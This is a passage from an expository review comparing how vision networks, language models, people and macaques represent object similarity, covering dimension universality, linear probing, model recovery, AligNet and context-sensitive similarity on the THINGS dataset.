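Widely shared dimensions are much more stable across photographs of the same kind of object than rarely shared ones. One measure of this is η², the share of a dimension's variance that comes from differences between kinds of object. A dimension that changes from one photograph of a dog to the next has a lower η². η² was about 78% for the most shared tenth of dimensions and about 29% for the least shared tenth.

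However, a high η² doesn't make a dimension property-specific. Dimension A has a perfect score but misses the frog, so it isn't an "animal" dimension. Participants' labels have a similar weakness. With 12 photographs of each object, five kinds of animal could fill 60 of the 64 images that a participant saw. The participant would reasonably call the dimension semantic, even if it were near zero for every other animal.

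### Does the way a network was trained matter?

The mismatch in VGG-16 might be peculiar to older classifiers if a particular architecture or kind of training produced the shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one respect, averaging universality over each model's 50 dimensions. Among 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs, architecture had no significant effect. Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted universality, and training on a much larger version of ImageNet made no significant difference.

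They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, although the task did matter in one well-controlled comparison. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variance in universality between these networks, but they all scored fairly low compared with the full set.

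Narrow training data can also reduce universality. Among four other networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half as much as those trained on varied objects. In a comparison of nine networks, those trained only to match images with captions scored lower than the others, but the difference was not significant. With so few networks, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

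### How the shared dimensions relate to people and monkeys

Across the 162 models, those with more universal dimensions agreed better with human odd-one-out choices (correlation 0.76). Mahner and colleagues also split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half, and simulated choices from each. On average, the universal halves matched 42% of human choices and the specific halves 37%. Chance is 33% and the noise ceiling is about 68%, so the universal halves achieved roughly a quarter of the possible improvement over chance and the specific halves roughly a tenth.

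Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques viewing THINGS photographs showed a similar pattern. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the neural activity more accurately (a correlation of 0.74), and the universal half of a model's dimensions predicted it better than the specific half.

These results make it unlikely that the shared dimensions are accidents of network training. But both comparisons use whole sets of dimensions, so they show that the shared dimensions are better at predicting choices and brain activity, not that any of them matches a human dimension object by object. A hundred networks could share an animal-related dimension that is also high for cages and mesh. This would be unsurprising if they had all learned from photographs in which animals often appear behind bars or wire.

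### ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices on the 1,854 THINGS objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and the researchers used SPoSE to obtain 66 dimensions for each.

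Du and colleagues found that the embeddings were stable and predicted the models' choices. Objects formed semantic clusters similar to those in the human data, and people could interpret the dimensions. Ramidi and Scharp mention labels such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and describe the alignment with the human embedding as strong. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that the choices of multimodal models were more consistent with human behaviour. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations, "while not identical to human ones", share fundamental similarities with them.

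The published human SPoSE embedding also has 66 dimensions, but this match is little evidence that the dimensions themselves are similar. The number depends partly on the method, and two embeddings can have the same number of dimensions without sharing any.

### Why these results need not conflict with VGG-16

The two studies obtained choices in different ways. VGG-16's choices were computed from the dot products of its activations, so every property that affects the activations can affect the choice. ChatGPT-3.5 answered questions in text and, like a person, could in effect disregard some properties and use others, depending on the three objects. The resulting dimensions describe ChatGPT-3.5's answers but may not describe its activations, whereas the VGG-16 dimensions largely do describe that network's activations.

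The models also had different information. ChatGPT-3.5 takes only text, so it had to judge the objects from words. It couldn't confuse animals with mesh because of a photograph's background or lighting, or a fence in front of the animal. It has also learned from a great deal of text in which people call dogs, frogs and tortoises animals. This alone could give it a more consistent animal-related dimension than VGG-16's, even without human-like vision.

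Even so, a model can have interpretable dimensions and align well with humans overall, yet still have the kind of mismatch found in VGG-16. People could interpret most of that network's dimensions too, and the labels seemed to fit until Mahner and colleagues looked for images on which matched dimensions disagreed. It would be straightforward to check language models the same way, because their embeddings cover the same 1,854 objects as the human one. This would show, for example, whether an "animal-related" dimension includes sponges and leaves out worms.

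ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 date from 2022 and 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced them. Results from these two older models can't establish how the frontier models of 2026 represent objects.

### Which language models judge similarity as people do

A larger comparison gives some idea of which differences between language models matter. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open-weight models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using the names of 128 THINGS objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car".

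The researchers fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's answers and compared it with the human SPoSE embedding. They used Procrustes alignment, with scaling and shifting allowed as well as rotation. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after alignment) / (total variation in the human embedding)

where the total variation is also a sum of squares. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, scored significantly higher than models without it. The number of parameters had little influence, as did training on images as well as text.

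The last result doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage of multimodal models in the study by Du and colleagues, because Studdiford and colleagues tested the models only with names, not images. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which Du and colleagues compared, also differ in many ways besides the ability to process images.

The effect of instruction tuning is harder to interpret, because the training might change how a model represents objects or only make it better at answering the question. A model without this training may represent a lion as more similar to a tiger than to a banjo and still continue the prompt with something else. Such answers add noise to its embedding and lower its score.

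This study can't show whether individual dimensions match, because Procrustes alignment allows rotation. Studdiford and colleagues report that RSA and CKA gave similar results, but those measures don't depend on the axes either.

### Properties that are hard to learn from text

Researchers can also name a property in advance, rather than recover dimensions from choices, and compare human and model ratings of it word by word. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on properties including emotion, how easily a word brings an image to mind, and sensory and motor experience. Both models' ratings agreed strongly with people's on properties that don't involve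 the senses or movement, but less well on those that do.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the gains were associated with its additional training on images. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. The two models differ in other ways, so this association doesn't prove that the images caused the improvement.

Relations between words can carry a lot of information about some of the words' properties. In the SRF paper, Mahner and colleagues applied the method to about 2.4 million responses in which people wrote down the first words that came to mind after a cue word. The resulting dimensions predicted people's ratings of nine properties, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how pleasant a word's meaning is. The associations came from people, not a model, but they show that a system could learn much about such properties without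 seeing the things the words describe.

Language models and VGG-16 therefore seem to differ from people in opposite ways. VGG-16 relies more on appearance than people do, while language models are weakest on sensory properties.

Ratings of a named property can reveal individual errors, such as a soft object that a model rates as hard, but they don't show whether the model uses that property to judge similarity. A model could rate the softness of every object accurately and still never use softness to choose the odd one out.

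### Brain activity as a further comparison

Du and colleagues also found strong alignment between the models' embeddings and activity in four brain regions, including regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. This alignment does not by itself show that language models and the human visual system represent objects in the same way.

Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested a related argument. Some researchers had suggested that language shapes human visual cortex, because models trained on language can predict its activity. If this reasoning were right, the same models should not predict activity in monkeys as well as in humans. Conwell and colleagues used vision models, language models and models trained on both to predict the responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs. Language models accurately predicted the responses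 of both species.

Monkeys don't have language, so successfully predicting the activity of their visual neurons from a language model's representation of captions isn't by itself evidence that language shaped the visual system. A simpler explanation is that a photograph's caption names the things in it, and those things influence both the model's representation of the caption and the monkey's visual neurons. For the same reason, the alignment Du and colleagues found does not establish that the models and the brain have matching dimensions.

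A direct comparison would recover dimensions from the brain recordings as well. Mahner and colleagues used SRF to do this for macaque inferior temporal cortex and, separately, for a version of CLIP, using images of the 1,854 THINGS objects for both. CLIP's dimensions included visual ones such as colour and semantic ones such as being animate. Van Bree and Hebart compared humans and macaques in a 2026 preprint, *Shared and distinct object spaces in human and macaque inferotemporal cortex*. SRF fits each dataset separately, so researchers must then pair the dimensions and look for the objects on which each pair differs. Mahner and colleagues propose fitting several datasets together, which would separate shared dimensions from those found in only one system.

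## Fitting and training networks to match human judgements

Researchers can raise a network's agreement with human judgements by fitting a transformation of its features to human choices or by training the network further. Higher agreement might mean that the network's dimensions have become more like human ones, or only that the same dimensions are now weighted in a way that better matches human judgements.

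### Linear probing

Linear probing multiplies a network's activations by a matrix of weights before computing similarities. Let X hold the activations of p units for each image, and let W be a p × p matrix of weights. The transformed features are XW, and their dot products give the similarity matrix:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ

If W is the identity matrix, S contains the network's own similarities. To fit W to the THINGS choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues turned S into choice probabilities with the same softmax that SPoSE uses, then minimised

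−(1/N) Σ log p(observed choice) + λ‖W‖²

where N is the number of triplets and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because W is so big. A layer with 4,096 units, like the penultimate layer of VGG-16, needs 16.8 million weights, more than three times the number of human choices in THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested each W on triplets of objects that they had left out of the fitting.

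After probing, the best networks matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices, compared with about 64% for VICE and a noise ceiling of about 67%. The transformations also improved agreement with two sets of judgements that were not used in the fitting, in which people had arranged images on a screen. Probing therefore captures something about human similarity judgements that extends beyond the odd-one-out task.

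### What reweighting can and cannot add

The simplest W has non-zero values only on its diagonal, so it gives each unit its own weight. This can improve an overall score without changing any dimension. In the earlier set of 20 photographs, nine of the ten animals are furry and the only other furry thing is a hat. If a network's similarities depended equally on fur and on a dark background unrelated to fur or animals, they would correlate with the human "animal" matrix at 0.74/√2 = 0.52. Setting the background's weight to zero would raise the correlation to 0.74, but the fur dimension would still leave out the frog and include the hat.

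A full W can also combine units, as when "orange", "round" and "on grass" added up to "animal" in the earlier example. But W can't separate two images with identical activations, and it can't produce a property that isn't a weighted sum of the activations. For example, no weighted sum of "red" and "square" is high for things that are red or square but not both, and low for everything else. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test non-linear transformations, which could produce such properties.

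Probing also doesn't determine the axes of the transformed features, because rotating the features changes neither S nor the penalty. Even a probe that predicted human choices perfectly would not show that the columns of XW match human dimensions.

### Predicting human dimensions from network features

Researchers can avoid the rotation problem by fitting a network's features directly to the human dimensions. Muttenthaler and colleagues used regression to predict 45 VICE dimensions. For most networks, R² was above 0.7 for the dimensions that matter most in human choices, but it was lower for less important ones. Dimensions for sports-related and royal objects were among the harder ones to recover. Across networks, odd-one-out accuracy from this regression had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy from linear probing.

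To estimate similarities between new images, researchers fit one weighted sum of a network's features to each of the 49 SPoSE dimensions, predict these dimensions for the new images, and compute how often each pair would be judged the most similar two across all possible third images. This works well for varied objects, and similarities based on combined predictions from eight networks correlate at about 0.90 with human judgements of 48 kinds of object that are not in THINGS. It works much less well within a single category, such as furniture or vegetables, where correlations for single networks reach only about 0.54.

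These results suggest that the mismatch between people and VGG-16 could come from the way researchers compute the network's similarities. If a weighted sum of a network's features can predict human dimensions, the network already contains much of the information that people use. A plain dot product gives every unit the same weight, but the brain, or even the network's own last layer, doesn't have to use the features that way. Avitan and Golan add that a network is unlikely to arrive at fully human-like similarities without fitting, even if it processes images much as people do.

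The reply is that the weights in such a prediction come from human data, so a network can contain information without organising objects by it. VGG-16 can have an animal-related dimension that is high for cages and mesh, even if some other weighted sum of the same activations would exclude them. That other sum is enough for predicting similarity judgements, but an explanation of the judgements also has to account for the weights. This reply would be much weaker if fitting reliably favoured the networks whose representations were already the most human-like.

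### Model recovery

Avitan and Golan tested whether fitted accuracy can identify the right network, using a method called model recovery. They generated artificial choices from a known network and checked whether the usual evaluation would pick out that network:

1. They fitted a separate W for each of twenty vision networks to 4.5 million human choices.
2. They adjusted each fitted network so that its choices varied as much as people's do.
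3. They drew artificial choices from one of the fitted networks, with one choice per triplet, as in THINGS.
4. They fitted all twenty networks to these choices from scratch, including the network that had produced them.
5. They measured each network's accuracy on images left out of the fitting. Recovery succeeded if the network that had produced the choices came first.

The adjustment in step 2 divides every similarity by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give the most similar pair a probability of 0.67 when T is 1 and 0.51 when T is 2. Avitan and Golan set T for each network so that the best possible prediction of its choices would be right 67.8% of the time, the noise ceiling for people. This made the artificial data about as noisy as real data.

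The simulations used 18 dataset sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million triplets, with 600 runs at each size. Guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time.

| Test | Successful recovery |
|---|---|
| 20 networks, a few thousand triplets | Below 20% |
| 20 networks, 100,000 triplets | Below 50% |
| 20 networks, 4.2 million triplets | Below 80% |
| 30 networks, 4.2 million triplets | About 70% |
| 30 networks, identifying only the kind of training | 73.7% |
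| 30 networks, identifying only the kind of architecture | 70.3% |

The networks were trained with labels, without labels, or on images with captions. The evaluation often failed to distinguish even these broad kinds of training, although networks trained in different ways tend to have different representations before fitting.

The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often ranked first on data that another network had produced, and four of the twenty networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. Reducing every network to 500 features did not improve recovery, so the errors were not explained by some networks having more units, and therefore more weights to fit.

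Several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human choices with a full W, and none was significantly better than all the others. The simulations suggest that even a network that significantly outperformed the rest might not have been the one most like people.

### Why the wrong network can win

Avitan and Golan identified two likely causes. One is that fitting changes a network's geometry, the pattern of distances between its representations of the images. After fitting, the distances in all twenty networks were closer to those of a VICE embedding, which stood in for people. Networks that started far from VICE, such as EfficientNet B7 and NASNet Large, moved a long way and were often outperformed by other networks on their own data.

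A regression across the simulations supported this. The network that produced the data beat a given rival by a smaller margin when fitting had changed the data-producing network a lot (coefficient −0.25), and by a larger margin when fitting had changed the rival a lot (0.50). Fitting pulls different networks towards the same human pattern, so the choices of a heavily changed network probably reflect that pattern more than its original representation. A rival that started closer to the pattern can then predict those choices with less adjustment. The penalty may add to this advantage, because the version Avitan and Golan used keeps each network close to its original similarities.

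The other cause is effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary substantially. A common estimate is

(Σ v)² / Σ v²

where v is the variance along each direction. Two directions with variances of 5 and 5 give 2, whereas variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. Networks with a higher effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover (coefficient −0.46). This may be because noisy choices have to determine more directions, so even the right network can't fully recover its own W. The regression shows associations, so it doesn't prove that either factor causes the errors.

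Avitan and Golan compared no fitting, one weight per unit, a W with only ten columns, and a full W. As flexibility increased, the networks predicted human choices more accurately but became harder to tell apart. A researcher who chooses a method by accuracy alone will therefore choose the one least able to identify the right network.

Real comparisons are even harder because the human representations that produced the data are never among the candidates. Avitan and Golan suggest testing networks on images for which their predictions differ, and limiting the transformation, for example by requiring non-negative features. They looked at accuracy and distances between images, not at individual dimensions. But their result supports the reply about VGG-16 that good predictions after fitting are weak evidence that a network organised objects as humans do before fitting.

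### AligNet

Linear probing leaves the network itself unchanged. AligNet instead trains networks further, so that their own similarities become more human-like. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, developed it because vision networks capture fine similarities, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as that between a dog and a fish. The method has four steps:

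1. **Fit a teacher.** The teacher is SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of its features, plus a constant, to the THINGS data. They used choice probabilities estimated by VICE instead of single choices, so that the teacher would also reflect how much people disagree. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.24% to 61.7%.
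2. **Choose new triplets.** They grouped about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's features. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. **Label the triplets.** They used the teacher to compute how likely each of the three pairs was to stay together.
4. **Train the students.** They trained other networks, called students, to give the same probabilities.

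The training in step 4 minimises

average over triplets of Σ t log(t/s) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where t and s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each pair, θ contains the student's weights, and θ₀ contains their values before this training. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the sum is 0.18. It falls to zero when the two agree. The second term keeps the student from losing too much of what it had already learned.

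The student networks learn from the teacher's outputs, not directly from human choices. This lets judgements of 1,854 photographs guide training on more than a million, but the students can also inherit the teacher's errors.

### Gains from AligNet

All the student models matched human judgements on THINGS more often, with relative accuracy gains of 21% to 74%. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected new judgements, called Levels, from 473 people who saw ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each triplet.

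| Triplet | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three images from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two images from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Networks can exceed the agreement between people because the two figures are calculated differently. A network's choice counts as correct if it matches the majority of all five people, whereas the figure for people compares each person with the other four.

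The biggest gains were on broad categories. On these triplets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and how long people took to answer also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two multimodal language models that Google has since replaced, did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks before AligNet on Levels, but clearly worse than the AligNet students.

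AligNet also helped with tasks that don't involve similarity judgements. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the networks a single labelled photograph of each class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved every network's accuracy on tests where the training and test photographs came from different subgroups of a category. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of these gains could come from what the students learn from SigLIP itself. Comparing these students with students of an untransformed SigLIP would isolate the contribution of the human judgements.

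### Did AligNet change the dimensions?

The main tests of AligNet measure overall agreement and the arrangement of categories, not whether the network's dimensions correspond to human ones. One example is relevant to the animal-related mismatch. Before AligNet, an image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. A better "animal" dimension could explain this change, but so could several new dimensions or a greater weight on an existing one.

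In *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, AligNet researcher Andrew Lampinen describes the aligned representations as "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable". The inference from human-like to interpretable needs separate evidence, because AligNet's training compares similarities, which stay the same when the axes rotate, so it doesn't directly reward dimensions that each stand for one property.

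Mahner and colleagues came closer to testing this in their study of 162 vision models. After nine models were trained further on human similarity judgements, the dimensions of eight had become more universal, meaning they had closer matches in other models. The nine also predicted human choices and monkey brain activity better. This is evidence that the dimensions themselves changed. However, the matching was between models, so it doesn't show that an animal-related dimension had stopped responding to cages or started responding to every animal.

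### Context-sensitive similarity

AligNet and linear probing give each pair of images one fixed similarity, but people's judgements depend on context. Born and colleagues built a model in which a reference picture changes the similarities. It first applies a fitted linear transformation to each image's features and scales the result to length 1, which gives a list of values x. The similarity of images i and j in the context of picture c is then

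s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

The matrix A_c determines how much each direction in the feature space counts. A small added network computes it from the reference picture. A picture of a deer, for example, makes the directions that distinguish animals count for more.

The data came from a task in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets, pairing the two chosen pictures with each of the other six. They tested three networks before and after AligNet training, and the table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each version matched.

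| Network | No fitting | Fitted without context | Fitted with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| Image classifier | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| Image classifier after AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Adding context raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 11% to 17%. In a separate analysis in the paper's appendix, the gains were about 8 to 9 points. The first column also gives some independent support for AligNet, which improved all three networks on these judgements before any fitting to this task.

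The size of the context effect is harder to interpret because people never chose an odd one out among the three pictures. Born and colleagues inferred it by assuming that two pictures similar to the reference must also be similar to each other. The "odd" picture is therefore always one that people judged less similar to the reference, and only the context-sensitive model has access to the reference. Part of the gain may come from how they constructed the task.

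Born and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not dimension correspondence. They point out that their model can reweight any direction, whereas human attention is limited to certain fixed axes. A stricter version could give each dimension a single weight that depends on the context:

s(i, j | c) = Σ a_d(c) x_id x_jd

This would work like INDSCAL, which uses differences between people to fix the axes. If the weights varied enough between contexts, most rotations of the dimensions would no longer fit the data. Changes of context could then help determine which dimensions people use, as well as improve predictions.

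### A test of the dimensions themselves

Researchers could test whether fitting or training changes a network's dimensions by repeating the human–VGG-16 comparison before and after, using the same triplets both times. After linear probing, the similarities would come from S, because the columns of XW have no fixed axes.

The images and human judgements should both be new, because the AligNet teacher learned from choices on the THINGS photographs. Otherwise a network could remove the known exceptions without improving on others.

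In the earlier invented example, the network dimension misses four of 20 animals and includes four of 80 other objects, so its correlation with the human "animal" dimension is 0.75. If alignment only gave this dimension more weight, overall agreement could rise, but the eight errors and the correlation would stay the same. If alignment reduced the errors to one missed animal and one wrongly included object, the correlation would rise to 0.94. Both kinds of error should be counted because a dimension could gain the missing animals and still be high for non-animals such as mesh.

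Testing the aligned dimension on photographs of animals behind bars, the same animals without bars, and empty cages would show whether it responds to the animal or the bars.
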